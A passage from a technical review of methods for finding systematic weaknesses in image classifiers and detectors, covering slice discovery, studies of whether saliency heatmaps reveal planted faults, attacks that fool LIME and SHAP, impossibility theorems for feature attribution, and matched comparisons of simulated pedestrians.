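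Gannamaneni and colleagues first tested the correction on artificial tables with known weak slices. When labels were fairly unreliable, the observed rates greatly understated the differences between groups, while the corrected rates were close to the truth or too high. With the least reliable labels, a search on observed rates recovered only a few weak slices, while the merged list recovered most of them but included more false discoveries.

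### Hats in CelebA

CelebA is a collection of 202,599 celebrity portraits that people have labelled for 40 attributes, so researchers can check CLIP's labels and the corrected rates. The network under test, a vision transformer, only had to recognise that each picture showed a person, and it did so for 94.44% of them. The seven worst slices the software found all involved hats, and the table shows five of them.

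| Slice | Observed error | Corrected error | True error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hat, no beard | 0.33 | 0.69 | 0.51 |
| Hat, not smiling | 0.36 | 0.60 | 0.45 |
| Hat, woman | 0.38 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Hat, young | 0.34 | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| Hat, no glasses | 0.33 | 0.54 | 0.45 |

The correction helped most for women with hats, the slice that was actually the worst. CLIP had put 7,393 images in this slice, but only 2,947 belonged there according to CelebA's labels. Across all seven slices, the corrected rates were off by about 0.10 on average, compared with 0.16 for the observed rates.

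The correction can also overestimate the error, and did so for six of the seven slices. One possible reason is that CLIP misses small or partly visible hats, which may also be the ones that cause the fewest errors in the network. Gannamaneni and colleagues argue that overestimating an error is safer than underestimating it. That is true for a single slice, but the overestimates also changed how the slices ranked. The software ranked women with hats only third, so an engineer with time to fix just one slice would have picked the wrong one.

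The seriousness of the weakness is also debatable. The network often labelled hat wearers "artifact", a category for man-made objects, and Gannamaneni and colleagues suspect that it was responding to the hat. A portrait of someone in a hat shows a man-made object, so some of the errors come from forcing the network to choose between two reasonable labels.

### Comparing the methods on CelebA

Gannamaneni and colleagues then ran the three embedding methods on the same network. The table describes the worst slice each method found. Overlap is the number of images that slice shares with the true slice of women with hats, divided by the number of images in at least one of the two.

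| Method | Images | Error rate | Share of all misses | Overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domino | 11,726 | 62% | 64% | 0.13 |
| Spotlight | 4,050 | 92% | 33% | 0.32 |
| Support vector machine | 2,642 | 43% | 24% | 0.11 |

Domino's slice held 64% of all the misses, so it nearly repeated the list of failures. Its descriptions, such as "a photo of the vocalist person", didn't help much. The support vector machine's caption was more useful. It mentioned a hat, but not that the model did worst on women with hats.

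This comparison favours methods that use predefined attributes, because the target slices were combinations of nine attributes and the Systematic Weakness Detector searched combinations of the same nine. Spotlight could use any visual similarity. Its slice had an error rate of 92%, well above the 69% for women with hats, so it may have found a more serious weakness that can't be described with the nine attributes. Gannamaneni and colleagues acknowledge that such a discovery helps only if somebody can work out what the images have in common.

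### Pedestrians in three datasets

Gannamaneni and colleagues also tested three networks on pedestrians: a detector on the BDD100k collection of driving scenes, a segmentation network on Cityscapes, and a network for railway scenes on RailSem19. For each network, the table shows the slice with the highest corrected error rate among the top five.

| Network and dataset | Average error | Worst slice | Share of pedestrians | Corrected error |
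|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN, BDD100k | 6% | Not blurry, partly hidden | 14% | 22% |
| SETR, Cityscapes | 1.5% | Adult, dark skin | 9% | 10% |
| PanopticFCN, RailSem19 | 64% | Young, dark skin | 8% | 100% |

On BDD100k, "not blurry" appears in all five of the top slices, which is odd because a sharp image should make a pedestrian easier to detect. But when people checked 60 of these labels, only 48% were right, while "blurry" was right 71% of the time. The denominator of the correction is therefore only 0.19, so each percentage point by which the observed error for "not blurry" exceeds that for "blurry" adds another 2.7 points to the corrected rate. The detector's apparent weakness on sharp images could easily be a product of the correction. "Partly hidden" is more credible because that label came with the dataset.

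The figure of 100% for RailSem19 is also suspicious. Gannamaneni and colleagues list this slice as 46 points worse than the average of 64%, which would make the corrected rate 110%. The correction seems to have overshot and then been capped at 100%. The label "young" was right only 42% of the time on these images.

On Cityscapes, all five slices involved dark skin, but the label was right only 55% of the time, and the test included the network's training images. The finding would be serious if confirmed. An engineer should have people relabel the 690 pedestrians in the worst slice, along with a comparison group, before drawing conclusions about skin colour.

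None of these results covers distant pedestrians. Gannamaneni and colleagues removed pedestrians who appeared small, partly because neither people nor CLIP could label them reliably and partly because size would have dominated the list. They also left out false alarms, because describing those would require attributes for everything a detector might mistake for a person.

### Generating images for the test

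Searching a test set can't reveal a weakness on images the set doesn't contain. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) avoids this limitation with PromptAttack, which turns combinations of ODD attributes into prompts for an image generator. It creates 16 images per prompt and ranks the prompts by the classifier's median score for the correct class. The median reduces the influence of a few badly generated images.

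For minivans, they chose five dimensions: viewpoint, size, colour, weather and background. These gave 18,720 combinations, too many to test, so they selected 1,230 prompts that covered every combination of values for any three dimensions. This technique, called combinatorial testing, can miss a weakness that appears only when four or five particular values coincide.

One of the worst prompts described the rear view of a small orange minivan in front of a snowy forest. A vision transformer labelled 300 of 1,000 such images "snowplow". It did not make this error when only one attribute changed, so testing one attribute at a time would have missed the fault. Metzen and colleagues suggest that snowplows are more often orange and more often photographed in snowy forests, and that the rear view hides the fact that the minivan has no plow.

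They also checked the result on 16 real photographs that resembled the prompt. The networks mislabelled between 6 and 8 of them, so the weakness seems real. But the generated images were a poor guide to which network was safer. ConvNeXt-B had mislabelled only 1% of the generated minivans and VGG-16 had mislabelled 25%, yet on the real photographs they made 6 and 8 errors.

PromptAttack can report a false weakness if the generator draws something other than a minivan. It can also miss real weaknesses that the generator can't depict or that are hard to put into words, such as a particular arrangement of objects. In tests with planted errors, an older version of Stable Diffusion did much better than two newer ones because it followed the prompts more closely.

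### Having a language model propose the attributes

Experts can leave important attributes out of an ODD. HiBug, introduced in 2023, asks a GPT model to propose attributes and assign them to the images. Chen, Zhao and Xu (2025) extend this approach in *HiBug2*, first called DebugAgent. They found that HiBug concentrated on the main object and sometimes mixed up meanings, for example by using "wheel" for both shape and colour. HiBug2 therefore also asks for attributes of the background and of the whole image, such as clutter and sharpness. It shows GPT pairs of images and asks how they differ, and it asks which properties might make the task difficult.

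GPT then labels every image, and a pruned search similar to SliceLine's looks for slices whose performance is at least 0.2 below average. With combinations of three attributes, the system found 1,086 such slices for a network that distinguished five kinds of bear, and between 2,014 and 4,808 for each of four detectors of cars and pedestrians. One of the more informative slices suggested that the bear classifier confused white teddy bears that weren't holding anything with polar bears.

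These totals greatly exaggerate the number of separate faults, because the slices overlap. Many of the slices may also be due to chance, since a slice needs only ten images. If a classifier is right 78% of the time, its accuracy will be at least 20 percentage points lower on about one in 20 random groups of ten images. Still, the lists contain some real information. When Chen and colleagues used them to choose additional training images, the bear classifier's accuracy rose from 78.0% to 83.9%, compared with 81.7% when they added the same number of randomly chosen images.

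The worst slices overlapped by 86% on average between detection networks, but by only 31% between bear classifiers. Chen and colleagues conclude that detectors fail mostly on inherently hard inputs, while the bear classifiers' failures depend more on the training data.

Chen and colleagues also argue that occasional wrong labels rarely matter, because a few misplaced images hardly change a slice's average. This holds if the labels are nearly always right, but on CelebA most of the images that CLIP had placed among women with hats didn't belong there, and the slice's error rate appeared to be 0.38 instead of 0.69. Newer models probably label more accurately than CLIP, but Chen and colleagues don't measure how often their labels are wrong.

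Other methods take their attributes from existing text. *A multimodal slice discovery framework for systematic failure detection and explanation* (2026) uses medical reports and records alongside the images. According to *CASPER* (2026), LADDER subtracts the average embedding of a class's misclassified images from the average for its correctly classified images. It then retrieves sentences that point to attributes behind the errors, much as Jain and colleagues match captions to a direction.

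### Predefined and discovered dimensions

Predefined dimensions suit a question chosen in advance, such as whether a detector finds children as reliably as adults. They give every slice a description and let an engineer show which conditions the test covered. But a search along age, clothing and lighting could not have found the copied border pixels that SpRAy exposed in aeroplane photographs.

In principle, methods that search embeddings can find unexpected failures, but the groups they return often mix several properties. Chen and colleagues cite user studies in which unclear descriptions confused people who tried to act on them. CLIP's embeddings reflect what CLIP learned to distinguish, so searches that use them also have limits, though nobody has listed those limits.

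The two approaches work well in sequence. A tester can run an embedding method first, look for properties missing from the ODD, and add them as new dimensions. As with SpRAy's groups, the tester then has to measure the error rate for each new property, preferably on images the search did not use, to avoid counting chance patterns.

### In what sense a slice is an explanation

Gannamaneni and colleagues describe weak slices as global explanations of a model's behaviour. Unlike a surrogate, which predicts the model's outputs, a slice works like a rule that predicts the model's mistakes. In the earlier example, the detector misses 40% of the pedestrians covered by the rule "partly hidden at night", and these account for 32% of all misses. The rule could be a good guide to where the detector fails without revealing anything about the evidence the detector used.

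The property that defines a weak slice may not be what causes the model to fail. For example, if most pedestrians in dark clothing in a test set were filmed at night, the model may perform worse on "dark clothing" even if only the lighting matters. In *Assessing Systematic Weaknesses of DNNs using Counterfactuals*, Gannamaneni, Mock and Akila (2023) compared simulated pedestrians that were similar except for the property defining a weak slice, and found that this property only sometimes caused the weakness.

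*CB-SLICE* (2026) comes closer to explaining the model itself. It builds slices from the named concepts that a concept bottleneck model predicts, which lets it separate two kinds of failure. A bird classifier might mistake a striped wing for a plain one, or it might recognise every feature correctly but misclassify the bird because the combination is rare. The first fault calls for better recognition of stripes, and the second for more examples of the combination. The method requires training a concept bottleneck model, so a tester can't make the same distinction directly from a finished detector's errors.

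## Tests of whether explanations reveal faults

Researchers test whether explanations reveal faults by building networks with a known fault and showing explanations of these networks to people, or to a program that stands in for people. The tests cover three tasks: confirming a fault that the tester suspects, noticing one that nobody suspects, and avoiding false alarms about a sound network. A method can do well at one task and badly at another. Most of the experiments date from 2016 to 2022 and used convolutional networks that were standard at the time.

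### The husky and the wolf

The best-known favourable result comes from the paper that introduced LIME. Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a bad classifier on 20 photographs with snow behind every wolf but none of the huskies. On 60 other photographs, the classifier predicted "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom.

"Why Should I Trust You?" reports an experiment in which 27 graduate students who had taken a machine learning course saw ten predictions from a classifier that distinguishes wolves from huskies. Eight predictions were right. The classifier mistook one husky on snow for a wolf and one wolf without snow for a husky. The students answered questions about the classifier, then answered them again after seeing the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations.

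| | Before the explanations | After |
|---|---|---|
| Mentioned snow or the background | 12 of 27 | 25 of 27 |
| Trusted the classifier | 10 of 27 | 3 of 27 |

This is good evidence that a heatmap can turn a vague suspicion into a definite one. It is weaker evidence that heatmaps reveal unsuspected faults, because 12 students had already thought of snow and the two errors were a strong hint. No control group looked at the photographs twice without explanations, so some students may have noticed the snow by looking longer. The students also never saw a sound classifier, so a student who would distrust any classifier after seeing a heatmap would have counted as a success.

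In another experiment in the same paper, people chose between two classifiers that sorted texts about Christianity and atheism. The worse one scored 94.0% on the original test set but only 57.3% on newly collected web pages, because it relied on details such as authors' names. The better one scored 88.6% on the test set and 69.0% on the web pages. With 100 people per condition, participants were good at picking the better classifier from the explanations, although it had the lower test-set score. They did even better when an algorithm chose a varied set of explanations to show them. Ribeiro and colleagues did not work out how to choose such a set for images.

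### Heatmaps of randomised networks

If a heatmap hardly depends on the network it is meant to explain, it can't reveal that network's faults. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested for this dependence in two ways. They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and checked whether the heatmaps changed. They also trained networks on shuffled labels, which the networks could only memorise, and compared their heatmaps with those of networks trained on the true labels.

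Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back to the pixels, failed, as did its combination with Grad-CAM. Their heatmaps look much like the output of an edge detector, which uses no network.

After Adebayo and colleagues had randomised many of a network's layers, its integrated gradients heatmap still showed the outline of a bird. However, the signs of the values had changed so much that their rank correlation with the original heatmap's values was close to zero. Someone judging by eye could therefore mistake the heatmap of a partly random network for a real explanation.

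The verdict also depends on the measure of similarity. One measure is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images. On the network Inception v3, Grad-CAM's heatmaps were about as similar to the originals by SSIM as the heatmaps of the methods that failed.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the choice of task distorts the test. An image of a handwritten digit contains only the digit, so a trained and a random network may both respond to it, and the correct heatmap could be the same for both. So they designed tasks where the correct heatmaps must differ. In one, each image combined two photographs, such as one of an espresso and one of a baboon, and the network had to name the object that belonged to a particular group of classes. In their examples, guided backpropagation highlighted only the espresso for the trained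 network but both photographs for a random one.

Guided backpropagation depends on the network in some cases, but the evidence for this consists of a few examples judged by eye. On ordinary photographs, its heatmaps still barely change when the weights are random. Yona and Greenfeld accept the principle behind the test but conclude that passing it is too weak a requirement to help anyone choose between methods.

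Other papers criticise the randomisation itself. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) argues that heatmaps should stay partly the same when only the upper layers are random, because strong activations in the lower layers survive. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests that random weights make gradients noisier. If so, a heatmap may change because of the noise, and a method could pass the test without explaining much. *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors* (2023) applies both randomisation tests to detectors.

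### Planted faults

Random weights are an extreme fault that any accuracy test would catch. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues also planted more realistic faults and compared heatmaps from 15 methods (*Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*, 2020).

| Planted fault | What the heatmaps showed | Did they reveal the fault? |
|---|---|---|
| Every bird on a sky background, every dog in a bamboo forest | Strong emphasis on the background | Yes |
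| 10% of training labels flipped | Almost the same heatmap whether an image had the right or the wrong label (SSIM 0.73 to 0.99) | No |
| Random weights in the upper layers | No change for guided backpropagation and some variants of LRP | Not with these methods |
| Images from a different dataset than the training images | Often looked normal, although the ranking of pixels was almost unrelated | Not by eye |

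The success with backgrounds is less clear than the high scores suggest. The heatmaps had an SSIM of 0.78 to 0.98 with a reference map, but that reference was weighted by each method's own heatmap for the empty background. When the reference simply marked the whole background, most methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70, and two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08.

Adebayo and colleagues also asked 54 people to act as quality testers for a company that sells dog-breed classifiers. Participants saw photographs, predicted breeds and heatmaps, and rated from 1 to 5 how willing they were to recommend the classifier for sale. With gradients and with SmoothGrad, the median rating was 4 for the sound classifier and 2 for the one that relied on backgrounds. With integrated gradients, the median was 3 for both classifiers.

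Most participants noticed that the heatmaps for this classifier did not highlight what they expected, yet some still recommended it. They rejected the classifiers with other faults more firmly, but mainly because the predicted breeds were wrong. Everyone saw heatmaps, so the study can't show how well people would have judged the classifiers without them.

### Faults that nobody suspects

In a follow-up, *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) added a control group and separated the three tasks. They trained networks on X-rays of hands and knees and on photographs of dogs, with one class linked to a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background. They counted a network as faulty if adding the cue to images it had assigned to other classes changed its answer to the linked class more than 85% of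 the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

They measured SSIM for three comparisons:

- Known cue: the faulty network's heatmap for an image with the cue, compared with an ideal map that marks only the cue. A high value is good.
- Unknown cue: the faulty and the sound network's heatmaps for an image without the cue. A high value is bad, because the tester would see nothing unusual.
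- False alarm: the sound network's heatmap for an image with the cue, compared with the same ideal map. A high value is bad.

The results for the hospital tag were as follows:

| Images and method | Known cue | Unknown cue | False alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands, gradient | 0.65 | 0.37 | 0.56 |
| Hands, SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.39 | 0.53 |
| Hands, integrated gradients | 0.67 | 0.35 | 0.46 |
| Hands, guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 |
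| Dogs, gradient | 0.71 | 0.42 | 0.76 |
| Dogs, SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.41 | 0.73 |
| Dogs, integrated gradients | 0.79 | 0.39 | 0.77 |
| Dogs, guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.81 |

False alarms are the most serious problem in this table. For dogs, the sound network's gradient heatmaps resembled the ideal map of the tag more closely than the faulty network's did, so a tester who saw a highlighted tag could not have concluded that the network relied on it. Guided backpropagation was best at marking a known tag but also gave the most false alarms, probably because a tag has sharp edges. None of the methods handled the blurred background reliably, even when it was the known cue.

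Adebayo and colleagues conclude that heatmaps don't reveal an unknown cue. The middle column supports this for guided backpropagation but less clearly for the other methods, whose values of 0.35 to 0.42 mean that the heatmaps did differ. However, the measure doesn't account for how much the heatmaps of two sound networks would differ. Testers also rarely have a sound network for comparison, and a difference between heatmaps doesn't show what is wrong.

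TCAV, which scores concepts that the user defines with example images, was less prone to false alarms. It detected the tag and the stripes when Adebayo and colleagues tested for them, but not the blur. When they tested only medically relevant concepts, its scores for the faulty and sound networks were statistically indistinguishable.

They then asked 200 people to rate dog-breed classifiers from 1 to 5. Some participants received a warning about possible spurious cues. The explanations were SmoothGrad heatmaps, TCAV scores or the training images that most influenced a prediction. The table gives the median ratings.

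| Explanation | Sound, no warning | Faulty, no warning | Sound, warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, no group rejected the faulty classifier, but people with SmoothGrad or TCAV rated it one point lower than the sound one, while people with no explanation rated both the same. The explanations therefore seem to have helped a little, although medians on a five-point scale are too coarse to show how much. Only the group with both TCAV and a warning gave a median rating below the neutral 3. Knowing what kind of fault to look for did not make SmoothGrad more useful.

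### Information that people cannot see

In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) dispute the measures behind these results. In one of their tests, heatmaps of pure noise scored 0.965 for a known cue, while an ideal explanation scored 1.000. Adebayo and colleagues had found an SSIM close to 0 between random images, so the measure evidently depends heavily on how it is computed.

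Their alternative replaces the human reader with a second network, which takes one heatmap and predicts whether it came from a faulty or a sound network. For each cue, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on simple drawings of shapes. They then trained the second network on heatmaps from 140 of these and tested it on heatmaps from the other 60. Guessing would give 50% accuracy.

| Cue | All images | Images of the affected class without the cue |
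|---|---|---|
| Small square | 80% | 84% |
| Stripe | 83% | 90% |
| Noise | 72% | 86% |

The last column is the most interesting because it shows the case of a tester who has no images with the cue. Cardozo and colleagues conclude that explanations often contain a lot of information about a fault, but in a form people can't see.

This doesn't yet give a tester a practical method. The second network had learned from 70 networks with the same fault, so the cue was unknown only in that it was missing from the image. A tester with one pedestrian detector and no idea what is wrong with it can't train a network this way. A general vision-language model could process thousands of heatmaps without that training, but it would need testing on the same three tasks, including whether it raises false alarms on sound networks.

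### Whether people can read a heatmap at all

Samuel, Kamakshi and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation of Saliency-based Explainability Methods*, tested the more basic skill of matching a heatmap to the label it explains. They took a network that recognises 20 kinds of animal with 96.6% accuracy and, for each photograph, computed a heatmap for each of the four most probable labels. Participants saw the photograph and had to pick the heatmap for the correct animal. Guessing would give 25% correct answers. Grad-CAM did best, with 43.9%, while integrated gradients reached 22.2% and FullGrad, which also uses gradients from the intermediate layers, reached 23.7%.

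In another survey, people rated how consistently each method highlighted the same part of a bird across several photographs of one species. FullGrad scored highest, at 4.51 out of 5, and Grad-CAM lowest, at 3.22. A method can therefore look very consistent and still give people little help in identifying which class it explains. Each survey had only about 20 to 25 responses, so small differences between methods mean little.

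People also rated whether the heatmaps justified the network's mistakes. All nine methods averaged between 3.11 and 3.38, barely above neutral. Adebayo and colleagues summarise a larger study by Nguyen and colleagues, in which heatmaps helped people no more than similar training images did.

### When methods disagree

A tester who compares several methods to catch a misleading heatmap may find that they disagree. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use explanations. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one method, and 21 had often found that the methods disagreed.

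What mattered most to them was which features came out on top. One of the paper's six measures is therefore the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common:

agreement = |top k of A ∩ top k of B| / k.

Suppose one method ranks a pedestrian's body first, the crossing second and the sky third, and another ranks the crossing first, the body second and a car third. They share two of their top three features, so the agreement is 2/3. Under a stricter measure that also requires the same rank, the agreement is 0.

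For an image classifier, LIME and KernelSHAP, which scored whole regions of the image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. Integrated gradients and SmoothGrad, which scored single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001.

The second figure probably exaggerates the problem. Two heatmaps can highlight the same object and still rank its thousands of pixels differently. The methods also measure different things, sensitivity for SmoothGrad and contribution for integrated gradients. Disagreement therefore doesn't prove that either method is wrong.

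When explanations conflict, users often don't know which to trust. Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations for a model that predicts criminal reoffending. In 86% of the responses, people relied on arbitrary rules, such as choosing a favourite method, or said they didn't know how to decide.

*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training models so that different explanation methods agree about them. Only developers can do this, and agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy, because two methods can be wrong in the same way.

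### Hiding a fault from an explanation

Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019) showed in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* that a supplier can hide a model's reliance on a feature. The supplier adds a component that recognises the altered inputs LIME and KernelSHAP use and applies a harmless rule to them.

For example, suppose a network relies on a watermark in normal photographs but switches to the object's shape whenever it detects grey patches. Nearly all of LIME's altered copies contain grey patches, so the watermark gets a coefficient close to zero even though the network uses it on every real photograph. Slack and colleagues demonstrated the attack on tables of data about criminal defendants, not on images.

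*SHLIME* (2025) looks for versions of these methods that resist the attack. Filling the gaps with realistic content should also make the attack harder. The simplest defence is to compare the model's errors on real photographs with and without the watermark, because the hidden component cannot distinguish these photographs from normal use.

An attacker can also manipulate an explanation by changing the input. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) made barely visible changes to an image that left the network's output almost constant but made the heatmap look however they chose. In one case, the heatmap spelled out a sentence saying that it had been manipulated. They attribute this to the geometry of the function the network computes and propose ways to make explanations more robust.

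This attack is little threat to testers who take their own photographs, but it shows that two images can look the same and get the same output yet have completely different heatmaps. That is a reason not to conclude much from one heatmap.

### The impossibility theorems

In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved limits on methods that are complete and linear, such as integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is complete if its values add up to the change in the model's output from the baseline. It is linear if it treats each feature separately when the model is a sum of functions of single features.

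Suppose an image has one feature, a brightness of 0.5, and the baseline is 0. Completeness requires the method to give this feature the value f(0.5) − f(0), whatever the network outputs for brightnesses between 0 and 0.5.

| Network | Score at 0 | At 0.4 | At 0.5 | At 0.6 | Value given to brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.2 |
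| C | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.2 |

Making the image slightly brighter doesn't change network A's score, but it raises B's and lowers C's. The explanation is the same for all three, so the tester can't use it to tell which network they have.

The theorem extends this to many features. It covers any rule that uses only the feature's value to decide between two kinds of behaviour near the image, such as "the score depends on this feature" and "it doesn't". If the sensitivity is the rule's lowest chance of being right for networks of the first kind, and the specificity is its lowest chance for the second, then

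specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity.

A coin toss achieves 0.5 for both, so no such rule beats guessing in the worst case. The proof assumes that the baseline includes values outside the range of changes the tester cares about, and that the class of possible models includes piecewise linear functions like those in the table. Ordinary neural networks satisfy the second assumption.

The theorem establishes that misleading cases exist, but not that trained networks are usually among them, so Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments with ten networks for each of three image datasets. They used the explanations to predict whether changing a pixel would affect the output unusually strongly, and whether making it brighter would raise the score. All the methods they tried, including LIME and plain gradients, did little better than guessing. But testers usually look for cues that cover many pixels,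 such as snow or a watermark, and the experiments don't show how well heatmaps reveal those.

Their own solution is to query the model directly. If the output can change at most L times as fast as a feature, then n queries at random points within a range δ detect an effect of size ε with probability

1 − (1 − 2ε/(Lδ))ⁿ.

With L = 1, δ = 0.05 and ε = 0.01, five queries detect the effect 92% of the time. The number of queries needed rises exponentially with the number of features, and ten watermark pixels would take about 20,000. A tester who paints out the watermark needs only one query per image, but has to suspect the watermark first. Direct queries can therefore replace heatmaps well for confirming a suspected fault, but much less well for noticing one in the first place.

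*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) adds a limit on ranking features that occur together, with a proof checked by computer. Suppose cows and grass always appear together in the training data, and one network relies on the cow while an equally accurate one relies on the grass. An explanation method must then rank the two features differently for each network, be wrong about one network, or leave the features unranked. This matters to people who want to learn about the world from a model, since retraining could reverse the ranking. It is less of a problem for someone testing one finished network, who only needs the correct ranking for that network.

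### Benchmarks with a known answer

One reply to all these criticisms is to judge explanations on a specific task with a known right answer. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) called for a shared collection of misleading datasets and faulty models for this purpose.

*Good-looking but Lacking Faithfulness* (2023) checks whether an explanation changes in step with gradual changes to the model or the data. In a network with a planted spurious correlation, a smoothed version of integrated gradients did better than the original both on this test and at marking the planted cue. This suggests such tests can help in choosing a method, although the evidence comes from only one planted fault.

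Li and colleagues extended a benchmark that directly measures false alarms. Researchers paste objects, such as a dog, onto photographs of scenes, then train one network to name the object and another to name the scene. A good explanation method should give the dog much more saliency for the first network than for the second. No method they compared was best on every measure.

*Saliency-Bench* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) combines eight datasets with about 56,000 images, ranging from pets to X-rays of luggage. Each dataset has outlines or boxes that mark what an explanation should highlight. In three of the datasets, the outline is that of the object in the foreground. The benchmark measures how well heatmaps overlap with the marked regions, and separately measures the heatmaps' insertion scores.

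Like other tests of how well heatmaps find the object, the overlap measure penalises a heatmap that correctly shows that the network relies on the background. Planted faults avoid this problem because the researchers know what the network uses, as in the test of grid saliency with textured backgrounds. Their weakness is that a planted tag or stripe is usually simpler and easier to see than a natural cue.

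### Tests of slice discovery

Methods that search for groups of errors, such as Domino and Spotlight, need the same kind of testing, because a person has to work out what the images in a group have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) showed 15 people 40 groups of images from two such algorithms and asked them where an object detector performed badly. The algorithms helped somewhat more than a naive baseline, but participants often had trouble forming a correct hypothesis from a group.

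Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2023), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, used no human participants and trained networks on artificial images to have known weaknesses. How well blindspot discovery algorithms found a weakness depended on how many others the network had and on which features defined it. A good result on a network with one planted weakness may therefore not hold for a real detector, which could have dozens.

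The table lists the main tests of people and methods by task.

| Task | Method | Result | Size of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirm a fault after seeing two telling errors | LIME | People who mentioned snow rose from 12 to 25 | 27 people, one faulty classifier |
| Judge a classifier that relies on backgrounds | Gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients | Median ratings of 2, 2 and 3 out of 5 | 54 people |
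| Confirm a fault after a warning | TCAV | Median of 2 for the faulty classifier, 3 for the sound one | 200 people across all conditions |
| Notice an unsuspected fault | SmoothGrad, TCAV, influential training images | Median of 3, compared with 4 without explanations | The same 200 people |
| Notice an unsuspected fault | A trained network that reads heatmaps | 72% to 83% correct | 60 test networks per cue |
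| Avoid false alarms | Four gradient-based methods | Sound networks' heatmaps resembled a map of the tag (SSIM 0.41 to 0.81) | Three datasets |
| Match a heatmap to the correct class | Nine heatmap methods | 22% to 44% correct, with 25% for guessing | 20 to 25 responses per survey |
| Predict the effect of changing one pixel | SHAP, integrated gradients and three others | Close to guessing | Ten networks for each of three image datasets |
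| Describe where a detector fails | Two slice discovery algorithms | Somewhat better than a naive baseline | 15 people, 40 groups of images |

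## Confirming the cause of a weakness and correcting it

Suppose a detector misses 17% of pedestrians in dark clothing and 8% of those in light clothing. It seems to have trouble with dark clothing. But properties often occur together, and in this test set most of the dark clothing appears at night:

| | Dark clothing, missed | Light clothing, missed | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Night | 160 of 800 (20%) | 40 of 200 (20%) | 0 |
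| Day | 10 of 200 (5%) | 40 of 800 (5%) | 0 |
| All | 170 of 1,000 (17%) | 80 of 1,000 (8%) | 9 points |

The gap disappears when lighting is held fixed. This means the detector has a weakness at night, and more training photographs of dark coats in daylight would probably do nothing to correct it. A heatmap that highlighted the coat wouldn't show whether its colour mattered. A weak slice or a suspicious heatmap only suggests a cause, which the tester still has to check.

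### Ways to test a suspected cause

The easiest test is to compare matched samples, as the table does for lighting. It needs no new images, but it can control only for properties that someone has recorded.

Editing photographs can test whether a detector misses pedestrians because their coats are dark. The tester lightens the coat in a photograph, leaves the rest unchanged and runs the detector again. Repeating this for a few hundred pedestrians gives a direct estimate of how much the coat's colour changes the share of pedestrians the detector misses. The main risk is that the editing software changes something else as well.

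A tester with access to the network's internals can switch off a concept instead, as in the experiment with dogs and frisbees. This shows whether the network uses the concept, but not whether using it causes the errors on a slice.

Developers can also retrain the network on changed data, for example with more night scenes. If adding night scenes reduces misses at night more than adding the same number of random images does, the diagnosis gains support. Retraining is the slowest test, but it also shows whether the proposed remedy works.

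### Matched pedestrians in a simulator

Gannamaneni and colleagues (2023) applied matching to DeepLabv3+, a segmentation network they had trained on 7,394 street scenes from the driving simulator CARLA. The simulator draws its pedestrians from a fixed set of 3D models, called assets, and supplies details that real datasets usually lack. The network did worse on some assets than on others, and the researchers asked whether the assets themselves were the reason.

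The counterfactuals in this study are not generated images. For each pedestrian in the smaller of two slices, the algorithm finds the most similar pedestrian in the other slice. It compares five properties: distance from the car, the share of the body in view, the number of pixels, the size of the bounding box and the position of its left edge. It scales each property to run from 0 to 1, discards pairs that are more than 0.2 apart and averages the differences in IoU over the remaining n pairs:

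Δ = (1/n) Σ [IoU(xᵢ) − IoU(yᵢ)].

If Δ is close to zero although the slices have different averages, the property that separates the slices is probably not the cause.

This works only if similar pedestrians tend to get similar results. To check, Gannamaneni and colleagues first paired pedestrians at random, which gave differences in IoU with a standard deviation of about 0.35. Matching pedestrians on one property reduced the standard deviation by up to 13%. Matching on more properties reduced it further, but with diminishing returns.

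They then compared the two weakest assets, 9 and 23, with the four strongest, using a table of 24,424 pedestrians:

| Strong asset | Lead over asset 9 | Lead after matching | Lead over asset 23 | Lead after matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.163 | 0.009 | 0.183 | 0.222 |
| 8 | 0.156 | 0.051 | 0.176 | 0.238 |
| 24 | 0.174 | 0.023 | 0.193 | 0.221 |
| 26 | 0.183 | −0.027 | 0.203 | 0.240 |

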